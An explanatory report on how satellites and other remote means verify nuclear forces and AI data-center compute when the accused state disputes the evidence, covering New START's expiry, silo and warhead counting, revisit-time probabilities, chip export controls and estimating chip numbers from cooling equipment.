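# Verifying arms and computing deployments from outside when the accused state disputes the evidence

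## What remote monitoring is and how its reports are disputed

Remote monitoring of weapons and computing means finding out, from outside a country, what its government has built or deployed. Governments do this with satellites, listening stations and other sensors. Since companies began selling detailed satellite pictures, university researchers and private groups have done it too. The hard cases arise when the government being monitored denies the findings and won't let anybody in to look. Either that government or its accuser may be lying, or the accuser may have misread a picture, and people outside both governments have to decide what to believe.

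Remote sensing is observing a place from a distance, mostly by satellite or aircraft. Monitoring is collecting evidence of what a state is doing. Verification is judging from that evidence whether the state keeps a rule or commitment, so two governments can agree on what every photograph shows and still reach opposite verdicts. *Technology and politics*, a chapter that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published in 1985, stresses that establishing a violation usually takes "far more than displaying a satellite photograph of a prohibited object", and that officials cannot separate their assessment from the political atmosphere in which they make it.

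National technical means are a state's own satellites and other distant sensors, used to check another state's compliance. For exported goods, the method is the end-use check, a visit or inquiry to confirm that an item is in the place and with the user specified in the export licence. It is meant to catch diversion, the transfer of an item to a user or use that the licence does not allow.

### Why states accept satellites and refuse inspectors

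The Soviet Union at first objected to all observation from above. It turned down President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal for aerial surveillance, and in 1960 it shot down an American U-2 aircraft that was photographing its missile sites. When the United States launched its first reconnaissance satellites, the Soviet Union said they violated international law and were essentially no different from the aircraft. It dropped this objection in 1963 and never officially explained why.

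According to SIPRI, the most likely reason is that Soviet officials saw how useful their own satellites would be, both against the United States and for watching everyone else. From 1961 until 1978, US officials would not publicly admit that they were photographing Soviet territory, which probably made it easier for Soviet advocates of satellites to win their internal argument. Another, practical reason is that a state can stop a photographic satellite only by physically attacking it, which SIPRI compares to firing on a ship in international waters.

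Unlike remote monitoring, inspections need the host's permission. Inspectors see inside buildings, and the host can turn them away without using force. Soviet negotiators held that verification must not prejudice a state's sovereign rights, including the right to keep military secrets from potential enemies, and that it should gather no more information than the treaty requires. It is hard to see how an inspector walking through a missile base could meet that standard. Russia raised the objection again in 2023, when President Putin suspended its part in the last nuclear treaty with the United States. He accused the Americans of seeking Russia's strategic defeat while "they keep trying to get to our nuclear facilities".

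States have always accepted satellite monitoring with reservations. None of the arms treaties that SIPRI examined mentions satellites by name. A 1979 Soviet article on space law called observation from space unlawful once it went beyond checking compliance with a treaty and became intelligence gathering, though in practice the same photograph serves both purposes.

### From the 1972 treaties to the end of New START

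The phrase "national technical means" entered arms control with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. That treaty and several later ones contain the non-interference rule, under which each side promises not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to use deliberate concealment that stops those means from checking compliance.

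No treaty specified the protected means of monitoring. The United States did not want to list its sensitive sensors, and feared that anything left off a list would lose protection. American negotiators believed that the Soviet Union did not want to legitimise US listening posts in third countries. Because the term was vague, it could cover new technology, but the parties could also dispute what it covered. Under SALT II, the strategic arms treaty of 1979, each side could encrypt telemetry (the data that a missile transmits during a test flight) except where encryption impeded verification, but the treaty gave only a poor criterion for deciding when it did. In January 1984 President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking the understanding on encryption.

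SALT II is still the best precedent for checking a nuclear agreement from outside. The US Senate never ratified it and no inspections took place, yet the United States and the Soviet Union observed its provisions until 1986. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) describes how the two countries monitored each other using satellite imagery and human, signals and electronic intelligence.

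New START, signed in 2010, went further. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers in all, deployed or not. To check these limits, the parties had short-notice inspections at nuclear bases, regular data exchanges, exhibitions of new weapon types and the non-interference rule. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States responded with countermeasures. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits informally for another year, but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington never formally answered. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, this is the first time since 1972 that no treaty has capped strategic nuclear weapons.

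Each side is left mostly with what it can see for itself. *After New START* (2026) describes the United States as relying primarily on national technical means, such as satellite imagery, to assess Russian forces. Independent analysts add to this by interpreting commercial imagery. As of late 2025, the two governments were also still notifying each other of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

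In January 2025, almost two years after the suspension, the US State Department assessed "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. Morić and Korda take this as showing that remote monitoring could detect significant violations, particularly those involving missiles and bombers. The inference seems reasonable for large build-ups, but it is weaker than it looks because, if Russia did stay within the limits, there was no test of whether satellites would have detected a violation. The American analysts also relied on knowledge of Russian forces from years of inspections, which becomes outdated over time. Morić and Korda themselves expect remote sensing to match the treaty's transparency only if the parties adopt cooperative technical means, agreed steps that make weapons easier to observe from a distance.

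Inspections had already stopped when New START expired in February 2026. Thomas Wright, a former White House official quoted by RFE/RL, called the treaty after 2023 a "zombie extension". But the expiry also ended the treaty's ban on interfering with satellites and its legal limits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that if an early-warning satellite now stops working, analysts could suspect that an attack is under way. Foreign Minister Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did. A satellite report of extra Russian launchers would therefore no longer show a breach of New START, only a departure from a conditional policy.

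No replacement is in sight. At their summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported no timetable in the declaration and no plan for arms control talks.

### Why compute became something to monitor

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems, and most of it consists of specialised chips in data centers. Governments that worry about another country's AI have few physical things to watch. Algorithms fit on a memory stick, but chips are easier to monitor because they are expensive, a small number of firms make them, and an advanced AI project needs thousands. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base their case for verification on these features in *An International Agreement to Prevent the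 Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

The existing rules are export controls. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The best chip Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's H200. For years the controls applied to hardware and left rented computing power largely unregulated. The Commerce Department had advised that a company selling computing capacity was not exporting anything, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

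On 16 November 2026 the department released a rule meant to close that gap. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence for covered chips if they know that a data center anywhere in the world will give companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, or with an ultimate parent there, access to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", the rule's measure of chip capacity. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, by a TechCrunch estimate repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Tang writes that the rule takes effect immediately, but both legal summaries tie its effective date to official publication, which National Law Review expected on 19 November.

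An agreement between states to limit compute would be another kind of rule, but so far it has only been proposed. Scher and colleagues have drafted one for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips outside monitored facilities. To find the chips, the coalition would combine supply-chain records, intelligence, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspect site at another state's request. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

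No such limit appears to be in force at the end of November 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Washington and Beijing agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but this sets no limits. According to the US Treasury Secretary, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. That understanding covers how armies use AI, not how much compute a country may own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

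So an accusation about compute currently rests on American law. A Chinese data center full of diverted chips may be evidence that someone broke US export rules, but China has made no commitment about compute that it could be breaking.

### Five points on which a report can be disputed

When a government or research group publishes a satellite picture with an accusation, the accused state can dispute the accusation at five points. The examples here are invented.

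1. Whether the image is genuine. The accuser shows missile launchers on a forest road, and the accused government calls the picture a computer-made fake.
2. What the object is. The accuser sees a missile canister on a truck, and the accused government says it is a length of water pipe.
3. What it is for. Everyone agrees that the new building is a data center, but its owner says it forecasts the weather and the accuser says it trains military AI.
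4. Whose it is. Everyone agrees that an air-defence battery stands beside the airport, but the host government says it belongs to a visiting ally.
5. Whether any rule forbids it. The government admits to twenty new missile silos and replies that it never signed a treaty about silos.

Better cameras can help a good deal in disputes over what an object is, but they cannot settle all of them. Morić and Korda reproduce a commercial picture of a submarine's open missile tubes, taken from above at a resolution of about 30 centimetres. The five bumps in it could be loaded missile canisters or protective water seals. A classified American image that President Trump posted in 2019 had a resolution of at least 10 centimetres, roughly three times as sharp, and a picture of that quality might well show which they are. If a state uncovered the tip of a missile for a passing satellite, however, observers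 could count the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads, but could not tell nuclear ones from decoys.

A sharper image does not establish authenticity, since a forger can make a sharp fake as well as a blurred one. It also does almost nothing to settle the remaining points, such as purpose. The 1972 treaty restricted the testing of anti-aircraft missiles against ballistic missiles. The same missile could be tested against either kind of target, so the American analysts turned to telemetry from the test flights rather than to a closer view of the missile.

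The gap is even wider for ownership. Two identical halls in Malaysia could each hold 2,000 of the same Nvidia chips, with one renting them to a local bank and the other to a Chinese AI company. Only the second would fall under the new American restriction on remote access, because of where its customer's parent company is based. The first hall's operator could switch overnight to a customer that requires a new authorisation, and satellite images would show no change.

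Whether a rule forbids what monitors observe depends on texts and commitments. In 2021, within about two months, several teams of independent analysts used commercial satellite images to find hundreds of new missile silos under construction in northern China. But no treaty limits how many silos China may build, and Beijing has consistently rejected three-way reduction talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. Where a treaty does exist, its parties can at least take disputes over its wording to a consultative commission, as the United States and Russia could under New START.

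## What satellites can and cannot show about weapons

What satellite images can show depends on the type of sensor, the resolution and the time between images. Outsiders can now use commercial satellites to count most of the silos, vehicles, submarines and aircraft that carry a country's long-range nuclear weapons. Warheads are much harder to count because they are almost always under a missile's nose cone or inside a bunker.

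### Optical and radar images

Electro-optical satellites photograph reflected visible and near-infrared sunlight. Their pictures are the easiest to interpret because they come closest to what the eye sees, but the satellites need daylight and a clear sky. Resolution is roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers. *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* (Glaser and Niemeyer, 2021) traces its improvement from 80 metres on the first civilian satellite, in 1972, to one metre in 1999 and about 30 centimetres on a commercial satellite launched in 2014. The 2014 satellite photographs a strip only about 13 kilometres wide, so someone has to choose where to point it.

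Thermal infrared sensors measure the heat that surfaces give off. Hyperspectral sensors split light into hundreds of narrow bands and can identify what a surface is made of. But some current ones resolve only 20 to 30 metres and pass over the same site infrequently, which probably limits their use for arms control.

Synthetic aperture radar sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through most cloud. The sharpest commercial radar satellites have a resolution of about 25 centimetres, though only over an area a few kilometres across. Metal objects such as cranes and missile transporters stand out in the images.

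Radar can also reveal vehicles that have already left. Each echo has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the point in the wave's cycle at which it arrives). Phase depends on distance. If a stone moves a distance d away from the satellite, the round trip grows by 2d and the phase shifts by 4πd/λ, where λ is the wavelength. Many imaging radars use a wavelength of about 3 centimetres, so a movement of 4 millimetres shifts the phase by about a quarter of a cycle.

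One pixel of a dirt road contains many stones and lumps of earth, and the satellite records the sum of their echoes. If nothing disturbs them, a second pass along nearly the same orbit will record nearly the same sum. If a truck drives over them, each one moves by a different amount, and the new sum has almost no relation to the old one. Analysts measure this with the coherence, calculated over a small patch of pixels:

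γ = |Σ s₁s₂*| / √(Σ|s₁|² × Σ|s₂|²)

Here s₁ and s₂ are complex numbers that give the amplitude and phase of each pixel on the first and second pass, and the asterisk marks the complex conjugate. A value near 1 means the ground has not changed, and a value near 0 means it has. On a coherence map, a truck's path appears as a dark line across a light background. Morić and Korda reproduce one such map, which shows the tracks of military vehicles near a base at Yelnya, Russia, over a few days before the invasion of Ukraine.

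The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a similar method to look for undisclosed activity at nuclear facilities between observations. But a dark line proves only that something disturbed the ground between two dates, and does not show what the truck was carrying. The method also works better on compacted sand, which keeps its coherence well, than on grass, which can lose coherence in the wind.

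### How sharp a picture needs to be

In 1996 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency published a table of the resolutions that analysts need for different tasks. Much of the data behind it was older still, but Morić and Korda consider it useful enough to reprint. These are some of its figures, in metres:

| Target | To notice it | To tell its general type | To tell its exact type |
|---|---|---|---|
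| Ships and submarines | 10–30 | 4.5–6 | 0.6–1.5 |
| Aircraft | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Missile sites | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Vehicles | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

At a resolution of 2.5 to 4.5 metres, analysts can make out the vehicles and equipment needed to load a missile silo. They can make out an open silo door at 1.2 to 2.5 metres. To tell whether an open silo contains a missile, they would probably need a resolution of about 10 centimetres, good weather and the host's cooperation. These figures are rules of thumb, and they do not agree perfectly. The table gives 1.5 metres for noticing a vehicle, perhaps because it covers ordinary trucks as well as the very large ones that service silos.

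Commercial satellites therefore pass the first two silo tests easily and may fail the third. Maxar and Airbus sell images that they describe as equivalent to 15-centimetre resolution, but they achieve this by processing the images with software, not by using a sharper sensor. Another company, Albedo, received an American licence in 2021 to sell images in the 10-centimetre range. Glaser and Niemeyer argue that further gains in resolution are no longer critical and that the important change now is how often satellites return. That seems right for counting silos and submarines, but less convincing for determining what is inside them.

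### Silos, and the Chinese fields of 2021

A missile silo is easiest to find while workers are digging it. The silos for the American Minuteman missile are about 24 metres deep and 7.6 metres wide, and digging each one produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. Governments usually build silos in groups, away from cities. The basic design is nearly 70 years old and differs little between countries, so analysts can recognise a silo even in a country that has not built many.

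Satellite imagery helped analysts find China's missile silo fields. On 30 June 2021 the Washington Post reported that analysts had found more than 100 silos under construction in China's western desert. On 26 July Korda and his colleague Hans Kristensen reported a second field. On 12 August Rod Lee, of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, described another probable site near Hanggin Banner. Analysts had also found new silos at Jilantai, a missile training area, and in the mountains of central China.

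Morić and Korda note that China keeps the size and location of its nuclear forces secret, so there were no Chinese figures to compare with the counts. The case for the fields therefore rested on the images, which showed large excavations in a familiar pattern.

Morić and Korda conclude that it is extraordinarily difficult to hide silo construction from imagery analysts, whether the project is large or small. The evidence is strong for fields of a hundred silos but weaker for a handful, because nobody can count the silos that analysts missed. It is also unclear how much the US government learned from the analysts, since it probably knew about many of the sites already.

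A count of finished silos gives the maximum number of missiles a country could have ready in silos. The true number may be lower, because a new silo can stand empty until its missile arrives, and a government may leave some empty on purpose so that an enemy has to aim at every silo.

Satellite images cannot show whether a closed silo is loaded. Analysts can look for the loading itself, which requires guards, cranes and heavy vehicles, but crews use similar equipment for repairs. Morić and Korda publish images of work at two Russian silo complexes and one Chinese one, and describe it only as "maintenance or loading operations". They would look for a pattern over time, since work that looks like maintenance but happens unusually often may be something else.

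### Mobile launchers, submarines and bombers

Russia and China also carry intercontinental missiles on large trucks. Analysts can tell the types of truck apart by their length and the number and spacing of their axles. They can also watch the few specialised factories that build the trucks, since most of these factories are well known. In peacetime the trucks usually sit in garages on their bases, where satellites cannot photograph them, and at other times they are out on patrol. So analysts who count ten trucks in a picture know only that there are at least ten, and they can infer very little from an empty yard.

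Morić and Korda think that neither satellites nor New START's inspectors could establish the total number of launchers with full confidence. After an inspection was announced, the host had an hour before it had to lock down the base, and American inspectors saw launchers leave during that hour.

Submarines that carry long-range missiles are easier to count because they are very large, have to return to port, and are built at only a few shipyards. Analysts can count them by watching the ports over several months, and they know from the design of each class how many missile tubes a submarine has. They do not know how many tubes are loaded on a given day. Some navies also have underground bases, so a submarine that is missing from every image may be at sea or underground.

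Bombers park in the open at known airfields. Morić and Korda used radar images of Russia's Dyagilevo air base to show how an algorithm could find and classify aircraft and detect which had moved between satellite passes. It is harder to tell which bombers can carry nuclear weapons. On the American B-52, the outward sign is a fin about 30 centimetres long on each side of the fuselage, which is a single pixel in the best ordinary commercial image. In peacetime neither American nor Russian bombers carry nuclear weapons, which stay in shelters nearby, so a photograph of a bomber does not show how many weapons are available for it.

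### Warheads

*Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*, a Congressional Research Service report, cites a Federation of American Scientists estimate for 2025 that Russia has about 330 intercontinental missiles, 192 submarine missiles and 58 bombers, with around 1,718 deployed warheads. Satellites can support the first three figures, but the warhead total depends on an assumption about how many warheads each missile carries. If that assumption were wrong by one warhead on every tenth missile, the total for the 522 missiles would be off by about 52, and satellite images would not show the error.

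New START's counting rules made the problem easier. Every bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, which is one reason not to compare the estimate of 1,718 directly with the treaty's limit of 1,550. For missiles, the rules counted re-entry vehicles, whether or not they were nuclear. Inspectors looked at the covered front end of a missile and counted the bumps. If the host said an object was not nuclear, they could check with approved radiation detectors.

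A satellite cannot count the objects a missile carries or check them for radiation while the nose cone is on, as it normally is. With the cone removed, a satellite could count the objects but not check them for radiation, so the count would be an upper limit on the number of nuclear warheads.

Stored warheads are the least visible of all. Analysts can recognise many storage sites by their bunkers, multiple fences and covered loading areas, and commercial images have shown such construction in Belarus. But a bunker looks the same whether it holds ten warheads or a hundred. Public estimates of Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons range from 1,000 to 2,000, which suggests how uncertain outside counts are. Russia says it keeps these weapons in central storage, away from the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them. Morić and Korda write that no one can currently verify this, and that many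 regional storage sites are fairly close to the launch units.

Satellites have occasionally photographed convoys moving nuclear weapons, but their coverage is not continuous and they would miss most such trips. Radar change detection could show fresh tracks at a supposedly inactive site. It would be better at detecting the movement of a large stockpile, which takes many trips, than that of a few weapons.

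### How often a satellite has to pass

Because so much depends on catching work in progress, the revisit time, the interval between two usable observations of the same place, matters as much as resolution. Morić and Korda cite a Sandia National Laboratories study for the estimate that loading a Russian SS-18 missile into its silo takes about 12 hours. That study, *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis* (Edenburn and Trost, 2000), gives 12 hours as a rough figure for replacing the warheads on a missile already in its silo, and gives no time for loading the whole missile. The example below uses 12 hours for either job.

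Suppose loading a missile into a silo takes 12 hours, a satellite passes over the silo every 24 hours, and clouds or other problems spoil 40% of its images. If the loading starts at a random time, the chance that the satellite passes over during those 12 hours is 12/24, or 0.5. The chance that it also captures a usable image is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the monitoring country will probably miss any given loading.

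If a satellite has a 0.7 chance of missing each of ten loadings, and the loadings are independent, the chance that it misses all of them is 0.7^10, or about 0.03. The chance that it photographs at least one is therefore about 0.97.

One picture of an open silo with a crane beside it could show a repair, so an analyst would want to see the same thing several times before accusing anybody. The chance of photographing at least three of the ten loadings is only about 0.62.

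The calculation also assumes that the work starts at random times, but orbits are predictable, so the operator can plan around them. If each loading starts after one pass and finishes before the next, the chance of a photograph is zero, however many loadings there are. The loadings are no longer independent, because the same timetable hides them all.

Edenburn and Trost recognised this problem and concluded that a satellite must come into view of each silo at least once in any period as long as the work takes. It need not take a picture on every pass, as long as the silo's operator cannot know when it will. In the example, a pass every 12 hours would coincide with each loading at least once, whenever the loading started. If the satellite photographed the silo on every pass, the chance of a usable image would be at least 0.6 for one loading and more than 0.999 for ten, provided that the weather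 varied independently from one loading to the next. Cloud can last for days, however, so the figure for ten would be lower if the loadings were close together. Radar would remove most of the problem with cloud.

Edenburn and Trost also worked out how many pictures a country would need if it could not photograph every silo on every pass. Their case was a force of 154 SS-18 missiles whose warheads Russia was to remove under the planned START II treaty, and might secretly put back. Let N be the number of missiles that crews rearm each day, T the time that each takes, in days, and M the total number of missiles. At any moment work is going on at NT silos, so a picture of a random silo has a chance NT/M of catching it. After K pictures, the chance of having caught it at least once is

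P = 1 − (1 − NT/M)ᴷ

If crews rearmed eight missiles a day and each took half a day, about four of the 154 silos, or 2.6%, would be open at any time. To have a 90% chance of detecting the work before crews had rearmed 30 missiles, the United States would have needed roughly 9,000 random images a year, at a cost of about $46 million. With 1,000 images a year, the chance of detection would have stayed below 90% even if Russia had rearmed the whole force. Working faster would hardly have helped Russia avoid detection, because more silos would have been open at the same time.

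Ten on-site inspections a year would have had slightly less than a 25% chance of discovering the rearmament before it was complete. But the first inspection after that would have been practically certain to discover it, since an inspector who opens any silo finds the warheads inside. Satellite images can reveal the rearmament only while the work is under way, because the closed silos look exactly as they did before.

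There are many more satellites today. According to Glaser and Niemeyer, constellations of small satellites could already photograph the whole planet every day by 2021, and images every few hours seemed close. Morić and Korda cite simulations in which commercial satellites alone had the resolution and frequency to detect missile loading. If the simulations are right, an operator would find it much harder to hide a day's work between two passes. Analysts would still have to decide whether the images showed a loading or a repair.

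### What the United States concluded about Russia in 2024

The clearest recent test of monitoring without inspections is the U.S. assessment of Russia's forces in 2024, described in the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). The United States and Russia suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, and Russia stopped sending data in February 2023. American officials therefore had to judge Russia's forces from outside, with the help of older declarations.

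Morić and Korda rely on the reassuring finding that there was no large-scale activity above the limits. The same assessment also found that Russia had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of 2024 and might at times have exceeded it by "a small number". The State Department called this a serious compliance concern. It could not certify that Russia was complying with the treaty, and it had already found Russia in violation for refusing inspections and withholding data.

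The concern about numbers was specifically about warheads, as one would expect given what satellites can detect. Hundreds of extra launchers would be difficult to hide, but a few extra warheads on existing missiles would not appear in satellite images. The State Department acknowledged that the treaty's verification measures had supplied information that national technical means "are not able to provide on their own".

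It also explained what the missing measures had done. Twice a year, each side declared its total number of deployed warheads and the number at each missile and submarine base. During an inspection, the host declared the number of re-entry vehicles on every deployed missile at the base, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted. They could check up to ten missiles a year this way. This was a small sample, but any false declaration risked detection because the host did not know which missiles the inspectors would choose. Each side also had to report when a missile entered or left service, which helped the other follow small changes in the number of warheads.

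The State Department wrote that some uncertainty about the exact number of Russian warheads would have remained even with inspections and data exchanges. Russia could have reduced that uncertainty. In December 2024 it repeated that it intended to keep to the limits, but it declined to discuss the American concerns or provide information that might have allayed them.

Outsiders can check very little of this. The public version gives no figures for "large-scale" or "a small number", so readers cannot tell whether a large violation means 100 warheads or 500. Further details are in a classified annex, and readers have to trust that American analysts would have noticed a large violation.

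An earlier State Department report, quoted in Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*, warned that American confidence "will diminish over time" if Russia continued to refuse inspections and withhold data. Each missile that entered or left service after the last declaration made the old figures a worse basis for later estimates.

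## What satellites can and cannot show about AI data centers

Satellites can show that a large data center exists, how far construction has progressed, and roughly how much electricity its equipment could use. The chips are indoors, so analysts have to estimate their number from the machinery outside, much as they estimate warheads from a count of missiles. The resulting ranges are wide. For xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, one published power range is consistent with between about 69,000 and 257,000 chips.

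### The parts that are visible from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is a guide to "hyperscale" data centers, which have a capacity of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. An analyst can recognise most of their parts at a resolution of 50 centimetres, but the small fans on some chillers require a resolution finer than 30 centimetres.

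| Part | Appearance from above | Common difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data halls, which hold the chips | Very large buildings with flat, often white roofs | A warehouse looks similar, though it has only trucks and loading areas around its edges |
| Substations, which connect the site to the grid | Grey lots with steel frames, transformers and cables | In China and in hot, dry countries they are often inside a building |
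| Gas turbines, which generate power on site | Rows of large units with round exhaust stacks | Many sites have none, because their power plant is elsewhere |
| Backup generators, usually diesel | Rows of narrow boxes without fans | Their total capacity may be well below what the site uses |
| Cooling towers and chillers | Blocks with circular fans on top, larger on towers than on chillers | Some chillers are indoors, and standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside |

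No single visible feature is enough to identify an AI data center. The research institute Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI data centers, looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together. According to its *Methodology*, this combination distinguishes a modern AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. The amount of cooling also helps distinguish AI data centers from those used for ordinary computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* records that workers began clearing land for three zones of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia at the same time, but only two later had enough cooling for AI work.

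Finding a data center is harder than recognising one. Epoch learns of most sites from news reports, company announcements and other databases. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because they had already seen the same design in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find such sites without some idea of where to look, since the buildings may be too generic.

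As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A year earlier the figure was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Much of the missing capacity may be in small sites or in countries that Epoch has only begun to cover, and it is not necessarily secret. But most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where companies file permits and reporters visit building sites. Permits are unlikely to be public when a government denies having the data center.

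### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the operator has to remove that heat or switch the chip off. The amount of cooling equipment is therefore a guide to how much power the data center uses.

Epoch's analysts first identify the type of cooling unit, count the units, count the fans on each one and measure the fans. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch has worked out how these features relate to the heat that a unit can remove. It then calculates

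IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power that the computing equipment alone can draw. The overhead is there because the cooling units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. To get the power of the whole site, Epoch multiplies again:

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

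One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute, which by the industry's standard conversion comes to about 212 MW. Cooling capacity should lie between IT power and facility power, so with a PUE of 1.2 the computers in this building could draw about 175 to 210 MW.

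The last step is to divide by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and the network:

Number of chips = IT power / power per chip

The power per chip depends on the type of chip, which analysts usually infer. Epoch infers it from the chips the owner probably bought about three months before the building opened. For a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200. To compare sites with different chips, Epoch converts the result into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

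This method has two sources of error. The first is the cooling model. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch's estimates have been closer than that in practice. Two were almost exact when checked against the true cooling capacity, and others were between 77% and 118% of a reference figure. However, Epoch had adjusted the model to fit these reference figures, so they are weaker evidence of how it would perform at an unfamiliar site. More broadly, Epoch estimates that the true IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of its figure 80% of the time. If its figure is 100 MW, the true value is probably between 71 and 140 MW.

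The other kind of error is misidentifying the equipment. Epoch once applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The figure was so unrealistic for a building of that size that it revealed the mistake, but a smaller error of the same kind could easily go unnoticed.

### How many chips Colossus could hold

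The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch's calculations for Colossus give a range of about 200 to 500 MW, which is consistent with the published capacity of 300 MW. This is fairly weak confirmation, because the range would also have fitted a site with a third less capacity or two-thirds more.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* provides the figures needed to convert this power range into a number of chips. It gives 139 MW of IT power for the first 100,000 H100s, or about 1.39 kilowatts each, and 62 MW for the 30,000 B200s added to them, or about 2.07 kilowatts each. It counts those B200s as 76,000 H100-equivalents, so each B200 equals about 2.5 H100s. The Federation describes the range as facility power, so the estimates in the table use the range divided by Epoch's default PUE of 1.4.

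| | At 200 MW | At 500 MW |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 143 MW | 357 MW |
| Number of chips, if all are H100s | 103,000 | 257,000 |
| Number of chips, if all are B200s | 69,000 | 173,000 |
| H100-equivalents, if all are B200s | 175,000 | 438,000 |

The highest estimate of the number of chips is almost four times the lowest. The gap is slightly wider for computing capacity, from 103,000 to 438,000 H100-equivalents, because a B200 does more computing per watt. An analyst who did not know the type of chip could therefore overestimate the number of chips and underestimate their computing capacity. Company reports add up to 230,000 chips of three types, near the upper end of the range for chip numbers.

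The cooling equipment can also change while the chips stay where they are. In September 2025 xAI removed some of the chillers at Colossus and began adding large cooling towers. Epoch lowered its estimate of IT power from 340 to 268 MW, then raised it again in November. xAI may have switched off some chips in between, but the images do not show whether it removed any.

The method works fairly well for a large site whose owner publishes figures. In September 2025 Epoch's analysts counted 121 chillers at xAI's second Memphis site, enough for about 200 MW. SpaceX later described a first group of about 110,000 processors there, using about 210 MW, in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that by June 2026 the site had enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power, while the company's figures implied 946 MW. Epoch had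 those figures when it judged the match, so this was not a blind test. Epoch has also cut its estimate for the site by about a quarter from the 1,246 MW given in a July 2026 version of its listing.

Whether such errors matter depends on the question. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia had 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, then the largest AI data center. Even if Huawei's true capacity were twice the estimate and Colossus 2's were half, the share would be only 29%. The images are therefore good enough to support the claim that the Chinese site is much smaller.

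Satellite estimates of chip numbers are far too coarse for the thresholds in existing and proposed rules. The new American rule on remote access applies above roughly 750 H100s, which need about 1 MW. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would regulate groups of more than 16 H100s, which need about 22 kW. The highest and lowest estimates for Colossus differ by about 188,000 chips, or 250 times the American threshold.

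### The steel structures at Ajman

The first of the Federation of American Scientists' two cases is about construction, which satellites show much better than computing. In October 2024 Khazna, the largest data center builder in the Middle East and North Africa, announced a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with 20 planned halls of 5 MW each. Khazna said on 15 October that it had broken ground. A free satellite image taken the day before, with a resolution of only 10 metres, supports this. It shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth, which a sharper image a month later showed was the start of a paved road.

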